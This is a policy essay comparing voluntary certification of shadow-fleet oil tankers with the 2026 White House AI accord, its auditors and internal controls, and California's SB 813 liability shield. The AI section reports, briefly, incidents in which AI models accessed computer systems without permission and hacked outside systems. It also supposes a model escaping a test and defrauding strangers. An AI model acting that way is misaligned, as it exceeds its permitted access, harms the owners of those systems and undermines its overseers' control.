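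There is some evidence that this kind of incentive works. De Bruyne cites a study of American hospitals that found preventable harm to patients rose after states capped malpractice damages. He acknowledges that other studies found little or no deterrent effect. But he expects a classification society to respond more predictably than, say, a driver, because it is a professional firm that can weigh costs. He suggests restricting the societies' immunity and making them prove that they were not negligent.

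However, a society's fee is tiny compared with the damage a ship can do. In a 1993 American case over the cruise ship *Sundancer*, the owner sought $264 million from ABS, more than 3,000 times the $85,000 ABS had charged. The court took the gap as strong evidence that the owner and ABS had never intended ABS to bear the risk. The owner also controls the ship every day, whereas a surveyor sees it for a few days a year. A society that could lose everything over one survey might refuse all old ships, including sound ones.

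The size of the fee is a weaker objection than it looks. Fees are low partly because they don't cover the risk of liability, and a society could buy insurance and charge more for ships in poor condition. A society that did careful work would also have a defence, although ABS had to litigate against Spain for about nine years before it won.

The greater problem is that liability deters only certifiers with something to lose. A small society outside IACS may have few assets and can close after a spill. If courts made large societies pay damages in full but nobody required small ones to carry insurance, the small ones would certify the worst ships after the large ones refused them.

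## Oil tankers outside Western insurance and class since 2022

An owner whom IACS members turn away can also leave the mainstream system. Hundreds of tankers now sail without Western insurance, and some also lack a genuine flag or an IACS certificate. They are part of the shadow fleet, tankers that carry sanctioned oil, often without mainstream insurance or class. Similar fleets have long served Iran and Venezuela, but the one carrying Russian oil has become the largest modern test of whether ships can operate without the system.

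### How the price cap used insurance

In December 2022 the EU banned seaborne imports of Russian crude oil. The EU and the G7 countries also capped the price of Russian crude sold elsewhere, at first at $60 a barrel. These governments wanted the oil to keep flowing while Russia earned less from it. They barred Western companies from shipping, insuring or financing cargoes sold above the cap, and left India and China free to buy, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's 'Shadow Fleet' Grows to 600 Vessels, EU Reports* (2026).

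The G7 has no authority over a sale between a Russian company and an Indian refinery, but its members and their allies can give orders to the insurers. Most tankers get the pollution insurance that many ports require from the International Group's clubs. Under the price cap on Russian oil, a trader confirms in writing that the price was at or below the cap. Shipowners and insurers often can't see the sale contract, so they rely on that statement, much as a surveyor relies on a shipowner to report damage.

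An owner could keep Western cover by giving up Russian oil or carrying it only when it was priced within the cap. Other owners had to find insurers elsewhere, and some go back and forth. According to S&P Global, tankers flagged, owned or operated by companies in the G7 and allied countries, or insured by Western clubs, carried 27.5 per cent of Russia's crude exports in October 2025. *G7 crude tankers withdraw from Russia with Urals rising above price cap* (Lin, 2026) reports that their share fell to 20.3 per cent in March 2026 as Urals, Russia's main export crude, rose above the cap. By May it had recovered to 33.2 per cent, which *G7 tankers support high Russian crude exports amid US sanctions exemption* (Lin, 2026) linked to a US waiver during the war in the Middle East. These owners seem to respond to both the oil price and the risk of government punishment.

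### When did the tankers leave?

Many tankers were outside the Western system before the cap began. The KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, counts a tanker as shadow fleet if no International Group club insures it and its owner, manager and flag have no links to the G7 or its allies. By this definition, the shadow fleet carried 10 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil in April 2022, according to monthly figures in *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026). Its share reached 28 per cent by November, the last month before the cap, and peaked at 68 per cent in September 2024. By June 2026 it was 54 per cent.

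The cap can't have caused all of the early growth. Europe was already buying less Russian oil, so sellers needed ships for longer voyages to Asia, and many Western firms had stopped dealing with Russia. Some owners may also have moved early because the G7 had announced the cap months in advance.

### How large is the fleet?

Estimates of the shadow fleet's size range from fewer than 200 ships to more than 1,300, mainly because they count different things. KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) counts only tankers that carried Russian oil in a given month, so it would leave out a tanker that spent the month sailing back empty from China. It combines cargo tracking with ownership records and the clubs' lists of insured ships. In October 2026 it found 184 shadow tankers among the 285 that Russia used, and 93 per cent of the 184 were more than 15 years old.

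Governments count more broadly. The British figure, reported in *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker* (Cook, 2026), covers ships that carry three-quarters of sanctioned Russian oil. Ukraine's catalogue, cited in the encyclopedia article *Russian shadow fleet*, lists every ship its government considers part of the fleet. FleetLeaks' worldwide estimate, in *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026), equals 15 to 20 per cent of the global tanker fleet.

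| Who counted | Ships | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|
| KSE Institute, October 2026 | 184 | Shadow tankers that carried Russian oil that month |
| EU, by June 2026 | 596 | Oil tankers on its sanctions list |
| British government, July 2026 | Over 700 | Vessels that carry sanctioned Russian oil |
| Estimate in FleetLeaks, September 2026 | About 1,000 | Shadow tankers worldwide |
| Ukrainian government, February 2026 | 1,337 | Ships in its catalogue |

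Estimates of the fleet's share of the oil differ less. KSE's October figures put it at about two-thirds, or 3.6 million of 5.4 million barrels a day. *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026), from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), attributes 60 per cent to sanctioned shadow tankers and about 3 per cent to unsanctioned ones. Ships with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried the other 37 per cent. Western insurers therefore still have considerable influence over the trade, especially in refined fuels. In April 2026, ships with International Group cover carried 71 per cent of Russia's oil products but only 25 per cent of its crude, according to *Russian Oil Tracker* (Dodonov, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2026).

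None of these counts shows how many tankers lack IACS class. They sort ships by owner, insurer or sanctions, and a tanker can lose its Western insurer and still have a certificate from an IACS member. The data on insurance are a little clearer. In October, none of KSE's 184 tankers had International Group cover. Of these, 78 had Russian insurance, and some of the other 106 may have had a policy from a small insurer elsewhere. *Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, counts more than 700 tankers "without reliable insurance", a figure that depends partly on which insurers PISM considers reliable.

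### Who replaced the certifiers and insurers?

The International Association of Classification Societies (IACS) expelled the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping in March 2022 because of the invasion of Ukraine, so the expulsion is not evidence that the register's surveys had become worse. The register still certifies ships, and Russia still accepts its certificates, but they no longer satisfy the many insurance clauses that require ships to be classed by an IACS member. Other owners switched to another IACS member, the Indian Register of Shipping, which in 2022 certified dozens of ships linked to Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company.

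Russian companies also replaced some of the Western insurers. Of the 176 shadow tankers that Hilgenstock and colleagues counted in June 2026, Balance insured 20, AlfaStrakhovanie 15 and Sogaz 11, and two smaller firms insured one each. These policies may be genuine, but a coastal state could struggle to collect on them. Some of these insurers are under sanctions, so a European victim might need a government's permission to accept the money.

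Some shadow tankers carried insurance certificates that no insurer backed. In 2025 it emerged that Ro Marine, a company registered in Norway, had issued such certificates without a licence to sell insurance. An officer who checked only that a ship had a certificate on board would have let these tankers pass.

A ship can also fake its flag by claiming a country that never registered it. EU forces boarded the tanker *Midag* in the Mediterranean on 13 November 2026 and found that its flag was false, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026). Tracking data had shown it under the flag of Zimbabwe, a landlocked country. A falsely flagged ship has no flag state to cancel its certificates or answer a port's complaint.

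### Does leaving pay?

The company that sells the oil gains most from ignoring the cap, and it shares the gain with the shipowner by paying more for transport. This gain depends heavily on the oil price. Urals cost $33–34 a barrel at Russia's western ports at the end of 2025, according to Argus price figures in Odessa Journal. By mid-September 2026 it cost about $110, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Rebuilds Shadow Fleet After Western Interceptions* (2026).

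The table below applies these prices and the original $60 cap to a cargo of 800,000 barrels. It also uses an invented figure of $8 million a voyage for the extra freight and insurance the seller pays to use a shadow tanker.

| Price of Urals | Extra revenue from ignoring the cap | Net gain per voyage |
|---|---|---|
| $34 | $0 | −$8 million |
| $70 | $8 million | $0 |
| $110 | $40 million | $32 million |

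The seller does better with a Western-insured ship at $34, but at $110 it could buy a $40 million tanker (also an invented price) and recover the cost in two voyages. The EU and Britain have since lowered their caps, which makes ignoring them even more profitable. Prices at Russian ports already reflect the discounts that buyers of Russian oil demand.

The calculation also helps explain why the ships are so old. A buyer who expects a government to blacklist or seize a tanker will want a cheap one. The fleet's age is therefore weak evidence that its owners left Western insurance and class to avoid repairs.

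### Did listed ships stop trading?

When the EU lists a ship, it closes its ports to that ship and forbids European companies to insure, finance or service it. Hilgenstock and colleagues found that 431 of the 596 listed tankers, or 72 per cent, loaded at a Russian port at least once after their listing. Between August 2024 and June 2026 they carried 1.03 billion barrels, about a quarter of Russia's seaborne oil exports.

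But a single later voyage is an easy test to pass. Only 129 listed tankers, or 22 per cent of the list, loaded Russian oil in June 2026. The February edition of the *Russian Oil Tracker*, by Dodonov and colleagues, gives a similar share for December 2025, when 140 of the 621 tankers listed by at least one Western government loaded Russian oil. These monthly figures make listing look more effective than it is, since a voyage to Asia and back takes many weeks. If each working tanker loaded every two months, about 258 ships would be active, or 43 per cent of the list.

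So listing probably made many tankers less useful to Russia without permanently stopping most of them. Even this may overstate the effect of listing, because some old tankers would have gone to scrap anyway and others may have moved to Iranian oil. The EU also chose ships because they were busy in the Russian trade, which makes it hard to find similar unlisted ships for comparison.

Sanctions on the sellers had a quicker effect, at least briefly. US measures against Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's largest oil producers, took full effect on 21 November 2025. S&P Global reports that the two companies' seaborne exports fell to 1 million barrels a day in the last week of that month, from an average of 1.9 million over the year. Yet KSE's monthly figures show that Russia's total seaborne oil exports were higher in December than in October. Other sellers had evidently filled the gap or were selling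 the same oil under their own names.

### Pressure on the registries

Western governments have also pressed flag states to remove shadow tankers, with some success. Tankers flying Cameroon's flag carried 25 per cent of the shadow fleet's oil in June 2026. By October, Cameroon was no longer among the three largest flags, and Equatorial Guinea was third with 11 per cent.

Many of the ships changed flags. KSE counted 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under Equatorial Guinea's flag since December 2025. Twenty had come from the registries of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 had already left, mostly for Russia's. Forty of the 41 were under sanctions from at least one government. The mix of operators also changed. *Russia tanker operators step in as others in non-G7 fleet retreat* (Lin, 2026) reports that Russian companies' tankers lifted 18.7 million barrels of crude in June, up from 16.1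 million in May, while Chinese companies' shipments had fallen from 24.7 million in January to 20.2 million.

Russia's own registry has become the main refuge for shadow fleet tankers. The Insider's *More than 100 "shadow fleet" oil tankers* (2026) reports that CREA counted 107 tankers that had joined it since the start of 2025, most of them already under sanctions. The pace then increased. FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026) cites Lloyd's List data showing that 86 more ships linked to the fleet switched to the Russian flag from the start of July to early October. Wickenden found that Russian-flagged tankers delivered 47 per cent of the shadow fleet's Russian oil in October 2026, up from 6 per cent a year earlier.

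The Brookings paper *Stiffening European sanctions against the Russian oil trade* argues that Europe should encourage flag states to require adequate insurance. This could work on a registry like Panama's, which has other customers to lose. Russia has no such reason to reject underinsured tankers, because it needs them to export its oil.

### Insurance checks and boardings

Since December 2024 a group of northern European states has asked suspicious tankers in the Channel, the Danish straits and the Gulf of Finland to prove that they are insured. A ship that gives an unsatisfactory answer can be put on a sanctions list. But coastal states have little power to stop a foreign ship that is only passing through, even if they doubt its insurance.

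A false flag gives warships more legal room to board a tanker. Under the law of the sea, a warship may board a vessel that appears to have no nationality, but it normally needs the flag state's permission to board one that is properly registered. EU forces had boarded six suspected shadow tankers by the end of August 2026 (Schuler, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026), but they often let the ships go. The *Midag* sailed on after its inspection, as did the *Soufia1*, which a naval force boarded in the Arabian Sea and found to be stateless (gCaptain, *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding*, 2026).

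Britain has been tougher. On 14 June 2026, Royal Marines boarded the *Smyrtos*, a tanker under Cameroon's flag, in the English Channel (The Maritime Executive, *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). In early December the ship was still anchored off southern England with more than 113,000 tonnes of oil on board (Schuler, *UK-Seized Shadow Fleet Tanker Still Laden With Russian Oil*, 2026).

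Seizures would have to be frequent to make the trade unprofitable. In the earlier example, with Urals at $110, a seller that owned the tanker would lose an $88 million cargo and a $40 million ship to a seizure. Ignoring the cap brings in an extra $32 million on every voyage that succeeds, so it stops being profitable only if navies seize one voyage in four (32 ÷ 128). In September, 11 tankers with room for about 10 million barrels passed through the Channel in two days.

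Boardings changed which flags the ships use. The number of shadow vessels under false flags fell from 112 at the end of October 2025 to 40 a year later, and those 40 carried only 3 per cent of the fleet's Russian oil, according to Wickenden. Pressure on the registries and Russia's wish to protect the ships probably also contributed. The tankers that moved to Russia's register now have a real flag state, and more of the fleet has an identifiable insurer, as the share with Russian insurance rose from 27 per cent in June to 42 per cent in October. The tankers that moved are also harder to board. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Expands Under Own Flag* (2026) reports that Russian warships have begun to escort tankers through the Channel and the Danish straits.

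The trade has continued despite the countermeasures. Russia earned more from fossil fuel exports in October 2026 than in any month since December 2022. Wickenden found that the volume was almost unchanged from September, so higher prices explain the latest increase.

### Who pays for a spill?

The *Caroline Bezengi*, a 25-year-old tanker under EU, British and US sanctions, was carrying about 800,000 barrels of Russian crude to India when an explosion flooded its engine room off Yemen on 8 June 2026. The crew abandoned it three days later, and on 30 June it ran aground on an island in an Omani marine reserve. By 12 August oil had reached the mainland, and a specialist who examined satellite images put the slick at more than 2,000 square kilometres, according to MarineLink's *Oil Spill From Sanctioned Tanker Reaches Oman Coastline* (2026). Salvage work was still going on in October.

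Nobody had agreed to pay for the clean-up, which FleetLeaks estimated in September at $200–500 million. FleetLeaks also reported that the registered owner had dissolved and no insurer had come forward. The flag state had suspended its registry because of fraud. The IOPC Funds, which compensate victims of tanker spills under international treaties, told Reuters they would not contribute because they were treating the explosion as an act of war.

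The wreck is weak evidence about the ship's condition, because security sources suspected a mine, which could have wrecked a new tanker in perfect order. It is also a less clear example of missing insurance than it first seems, since the pollution treaties exempt any ship's owner and insurer from liability for damage caused by war. A mainstream owner might have had separate war insurance, though, and would at least still have existed when Oman needed someone to hire a salvage company. *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (FleetLeaks, 2026), a commentary first published in *Fortune*, takes the wreck as proof that the rules of the sea are "fundamentally voluntary". That was more or less true for the owner, but Oman had no choice about bearing the risk.

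### Pushed out or opted out?

Much of the shadow fleet is a poor test of voluntary certification, because a good test needs ships that could have stayed certified but left to avoid the certifier's demands. Of the 176 shadow tankers that carried Russian oil in June 2026, 129 were on the EU's sanctions list. European companies may not insure or class these ships, whatever their condition, so being outside the system is now a better sign of what a tanker carries than of how sound it is.

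The price of oil helps to distinguish tankers that were pushed out from those that left for profit. If tankers stayed in the shadow fleet only to carry oil sold above the cap, many should have returned when Urals fell to about $34 a barrel. Yet shadow tankers still carried 56 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil in December 2025, according to KSE. Most could not easily have returned, because they or their owners were under sanctions. Other owners may have kept their tankers in the shadow fleet because they expected prices to recover, as they soon did.

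Some owners chose to give up Western insurance for money, including anyone who bought an old tanker in 2023 to carry oil above the price cap. But the rule they were avoiding concerned the price of the cargo, and freedom from club inspections may have been only a side benefit. Finding out whether the ships became more dangerous would require comparing their accidents with those of mainstream tankers of the same age. That would be difficult because Ukraine has attacked some of the ships that left, including the *Virat* and the *Kairos* in November 2025.

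To operate outside Western insurance and class, a tanker needs customers who accept other papers and someone to supply those papers. China took 30 per cent of the shadow fleet's Russian oil in October 2026 and India 15 per cent, while the destination of another 47 per cent was unknown. Russia supplied a flag, insurers and a classification society. No government is willing to do this for an ordinary owner who wants to avoid a $3 million repair. Even if there are 1,000 shadow tankers, as estimated, at least four-fifths of the world's tanker fleet is outside the trade.

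Some of the tankers may return to Western insurance and class. In October 2026 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, said that Washington would move some ships out of "the bad-guy fleet" (Morizur, *Can a US-Approved Sale Clean a Shadow Fleet Tanker?*, 2026). INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, has set out conditions for readmitting such ships (The Maritime Executive, *Tanker Industry Highlights Conditions to “Rehabilitate” Shadow Fleet*, 2026). Readmission would let surveyors and insurers oversee old tankers again. It would also raise the ships' resale value, and owners who expect another amnesty have less to lose by leaving. Requiring a thorough survey and full repairs before readmission would reduce that advantage.

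## The 2026 White House Accord and its outside auditors

A tanker that leaves Western insurance and class needs somebody to supply other papers. A company that left the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would need no substitute, because the accord doesn't make any contract, permit or legal protection depend on membership. President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed it on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official name for AI in general.)

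The accord's six signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House's December statement lists as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) links the accord's wording to a series of incidents in which models accessed computer systems without permission. Anthropic had reported four, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed others that began in tests.

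Mark Zuckerberg of Meta drafted the accord, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it among the guests at a White House lunch, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Administration officials also helped shape the text, but the signatories largely wrote their own obligations. Shipowners, by contrast, had only a minority of the seats on the committee of Lloyd's Register.

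Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had made similar promises to the White House in 2023, so a general dislike of voluntary commitments does not explain why they did not sign.

### Four commitments and their dates

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reprints much of the text, which calls for "four layers of controls and audits" at each company. The accord set no dates, but the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on some.

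| What the accord asks for | Date agreed in December | Still without a date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' abilities and alignment, and stop them hacking | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Full operation of the controls |
| An internal team that checks the controls and sees that problems are fixed | Team formed by 31 December | Its first check |
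| An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently | Auditor hired by 31 December | Start and end of the audit |
| An independent committee of the board that receives the reports | First meeting by 31 January, as an aim | Later meetings |

The White House said only that the companies "will aim to" hold the board meeting, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that signed a contract on 31 December and received its first report in 2028 would have met every date set so far.

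A company that missed a deadline would face no set penalty. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", but the administration announced no way to enforce the accord, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

### What the text leaves open

The accord accepts an "auditor or evaluator", so a narrow test of one model may be enough. It does not require either to have any accreditation or experience.

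The Accord also does not define independence, so an auditor could qualify as independent while earning most of its income from the company it audits or hoping to sell it other services. The board committee must also be independent, but a director who doesn't work for the company can still owe the seat to a founder who controls the shareholders' votes.

The accord also does not specify what the auditor may see. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it could not prepare a model for them. A signatory may give its auditor this kind of access, or only policy documents and a login to the public product.

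The auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. A filter meant to block half of all requests for help with a cyberattack passes if it blocks half. The company also writes the "minimum internal standards", and it may hire the auditor a month before they exist. The accord lists areas the controls should cover, including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk in any of them.

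The audit report goes to the board committee. The company need not publish it or send it to the government or customers, although the accord says that the four layers will give confidence to the company's "customers, and the public". If the auditor finds a serious fault, the committee must ensure that the company fixes it. The accord sets no deadline for the fix and does not require the company to hold back a release, whereas a shipowner who misses a repair deadline can lose the ship's class.

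### Two audits that would both comply

Suppose two signatories each have ten AI systems, one of which is an internal coding agent whose controls do not work. Both hire an auditor on time. The details and costs are invented.

| | Developer X | Developer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor | A consultancy that advised on the controls | A firm with no other business with Y |
| Scope | The flagship chatbot | Three systems that the auditor picks at random |
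| Access | Policy documents and the public product | Internal versions, training records and staff interviews |
| Cost | $400,000 | $2 million |
| Report | Two pages for the board committee | Full report for the committee, summary for the public |
| Chance of finding the fault | 0% | 24% |

Y's auditor has a 30 per cent chance of picking the faulty system. Assuming it then has an 80 per cent chance of noticing the fault, its overall chance of finding it is 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8). If it examined all ten systems, that chance would be 80 per cent. X's auditor cannot find the fault, because X never showed the auditor the coding agent.

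X's audit resembles the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels and Y's the second, but both companies can truthfully say they signed the accord and hired an outside auditor. The fees matter less than what Y could lose if its auditor finds the fault and Y has to delay a product. A developer that cared only about profit would therefore choose X's auditor, and nobody can reject that choice under the accord. Cargo insurers solved this problem by naming the classification societies whose certificates they accept at the agreed premium.

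Y can still set itself apart by publishing what its auditor examined, but this helps only if customers notice X's silence and care about risks to other people.

### Objections from audit firms

Two people from the audit business have criticised these gaps. One is Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of vastly different rigour. For example, one assessor might have helped design the controls it later judges. She also warns that customers may mistake a narrow favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their commercial ties to the client, publish their methods and have their work reviewed by outsiders.

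Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, writes in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible audit market also protects auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't.

Both firms stand to gain from such rules. If the accord required accreditation, established audit firms that already have it would win business from small specialist groups that may understand frontier models better. The accord is short and public, so readers can see for themselves that the definitions are missing, but the firms' proposed remedy calls for more caution. Desai concedes part of this when she says that the job needs both technical evaluators and assurance professionals, and that neither background is enough for every part of it.

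### How companies kept earlier promises

Five of the six signatories had already promised outside testing. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. One was to have people inside and outside the company test AI systems for security before release. Eight more firms, including Nvidia, joined that September. Apple joined in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024), but Musk's xAI never did.

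Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments. They gave credit only for conduct a company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

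These scores show that two years after the promises, outsiders could not tell whether most companies had kept the one to secure their models. Any of the 11 companies may have had good security and kept quiet about it, partly to avoid helping thieves, and the rubric would have given it no credit. The 2026 accord could also leave outsiders unable to tell whether companies keep their promises, since it too lets companies keep the evidence to themselves.

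At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before a summit in Paris the following February. The number of signatories later grew to 20. METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in 2025, including all six that later signed the White House accord. xAI released only a draft in time for Paris. It said it would revise the draft within three months, missed that deadline and published a final version in August 2025.

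METR's count is a generous test because a vague framework counts as much as a strict one. But it suggests that companies are more likely to keep a promise that has a date and a result anyone can check. The promise to hire an auditor by 31 December meets both conditions if the companies name the auditor. Outsiders would find it much harder to judge the quality of the audit.

A more recent arrangement was less open than either. In August 2026, the White House and leading developers agreed on a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that the text stayed secret, which annoyed smaller developers. Outsiders therefore could not score compliance with it.

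### The case for the accord

Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and something "the whole industry could come to". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also called it a start. That is a reasonable defence of a short text. Amodei has called for slower development of frontier models, while Huang stresses that safety and innovation do not conflict, so a demanding standard would probably have lost some of the six. Lloyd's Register also graded ships for decades before it published rules for building them.

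The accord could become stricter because the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), they will deal with the task force through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. That gives them a place to write a common standard, but it also means that the companies under audit would write it.

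The board committee may be the most useful of the four layers. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team alone would not have solved that problem, but a committee that hears directly from the internal team and the outside auditor might, if its members were willing to overrule the chief executive.

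Defenders can also point to the December meeting. The accord had deadlines within ten weeks, and Semafor judged that the meeting "adds heft" to it, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). A journalist can now ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is.

A company might also keep its promises in order to make a stricter law less likely. The accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and members of Congress have proposed bills on frontier AI. Suppose a law would cost each signatory $500 million, and one company's refusal to make a change its auditor wants would raise the chance of the law by five percentage points. The refusal would cost that company $25 million on average, so it would accept a change that cost $20 million but refuse a delay that cost $200 million. Its refusal would also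 cost the other five signatories $125 million between them, which it has no financial reason to consider.

The threat also has to be believable. Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that House Speaker Mike Johnson called agreement in Congress elusive. Democrats won Congress in November, which makes a bill more likely to pass, but Trump could veto it. The accord may even weaken the threat, because opponents of a law can say that the industry is already dealing with the problem. David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, responded to the signing by saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. But Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

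### What would a company lose by withdrawing?

In the earlier comparison, the accord itself adds nothing to liability avoided (L), insurance saved (I) or access to markets (M). A company that withdrew would face the same lawsuits under the same laws. OpenAI, for example, is defending a class action over one of its models' break-ins, and the accord gives it no protection. Withdrawing could raise or lower a developer's liability, because people suing it might cite the withdrawal as a sign of carelessness, but if it stayed in, they might obtain a damning audit report.

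That leaves scrutiny and reputation (R). Newspapers would report a withdrawal, some staff might leave, and Anthropic, which is preparing to sell shares to the public, would have to explain itself to investors. The company would also annoy a president who signed the document in person. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October the task force told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The warning came with no stated punishment, but a government has many ways to put pressure on a company that wants contracts or permits from it.

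*Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission helps to run the task force. The commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include a developer that advertised an audit it never had. The commission therefore has some power over a signatory that lies about its compliance, but much less over one that openly leaves the accord.

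In the invented example of a firm deciding whether to certify, lost reputation would cost $30 million and the delay the certifier demanded would cost $200 million. With L, I and M at zero, that firm would leave the accord rather than accept the delay. But it is unlikely to face this choice because the accord lets it pick the auditor and set the scope. Developer X avoids the delay for $400,000 and stays on the list.

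## California's SB 813 and protection from liability

A developer that signed the White House accord faces the same lawsuits as one that did not. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed changing this by giving certified developers a liability shield. Dean Ball wrote the paper as a fellow of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, a California bill built on the same idea. The bill became law in September 2026, but without the shield.

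### Ball's proposal

A legislature would set up a commission to license private certifiers. Developers could apply to any of them or to none. Each certifier would publish safety and security standards and audit its clients once a year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) for harm that someone else caused by misusing its model. If a fraudster used a certified developer's chatbot to steal from pensioners, the victims could sue the fraudster but not the developer.

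The shield would not protect a developer that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would also not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as fraud against strangers by a model that escaped from a test. Claims under consumer protection or civil rights statutes would remain. A certifier could withdraw the shield from a developer that broke its rules, and the commission could revoke the licence of a certifier that ignored violations.

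Ball compares AI with telephones and electricity. Victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company, and he thinks AI needs similar protection because it has so many uses. He also fears that judges and juries with no expertise would otherwise write the first AI safety standards, based on whichever accident reached court first. The comparison with telephones is imperfect, because a phone company can't easily build a telephone that won't work for fraudsters, but AI developers already train their models to refuse to help them.

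He wants several certifiers because a single regulator tends to add rules and costs over time. Competing certifiers could also try different methods, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems, and could specialise in areas such as open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

Competing certifiers might also win clients by asking less of them. Ball's main safeguard is that if the commission revokes a certifier's licence, all its clients lose their protection from liability, including those that did nothing wrong. This would give developers a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lax. The commission would also audit certifiers before renewing their licences, and the law could limit how many of their staff came from the AI industry.

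### How SB 813 lost its shield

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records. Its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text in March. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the later versions, which differ most in what a certificate or audit would do for a developer in court.

| Version | Who would approve the certifiers | Effect in a damages suit |
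|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney General | Complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney General | Court presumes reasonable care unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | New state commission | None |
| July 2026 | State agency, using the commission's criteria | An audit is relevant evidence but does not settle the case |
| September 2026, enacted | Government Operations Agency | Same as July |

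The March 2025 version went much further than Ball had. It protected developers from liability for any injury or property damage from a certified system, not just damage from misuse, and gave companies that used the system the same protection. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for the bill's first hearing, called this "near total immunity". In its example, a taxi company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the taxi company or the developer.

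Fathom, the bill's sponsor, and 21 individuals, including academics, supported this version. Fathom told the committee that it was one of only a handful of organisations that could qualify as certifiers, so it stood to gain from the bill. The opponents included the Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members sue companies, and the Children's Advocacy Institute. Two business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, also opposed the bill, although it would have protected many of their members from liability. They complained that terms such as "heightened care" were vague and wanted industry to have more say in the standards. Their opposition suggests that many technology companies did not value that protection highly, but it is weak evidence about frontier developers, which are a small minority of the groups' members.

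McNerney agreed in April 2025 to replace the complete defence with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) summarises the new wording. A court would assume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, and the injured person could rebut this with evidence. The presumption protected only developers. The committee held the bill back on 23 May.

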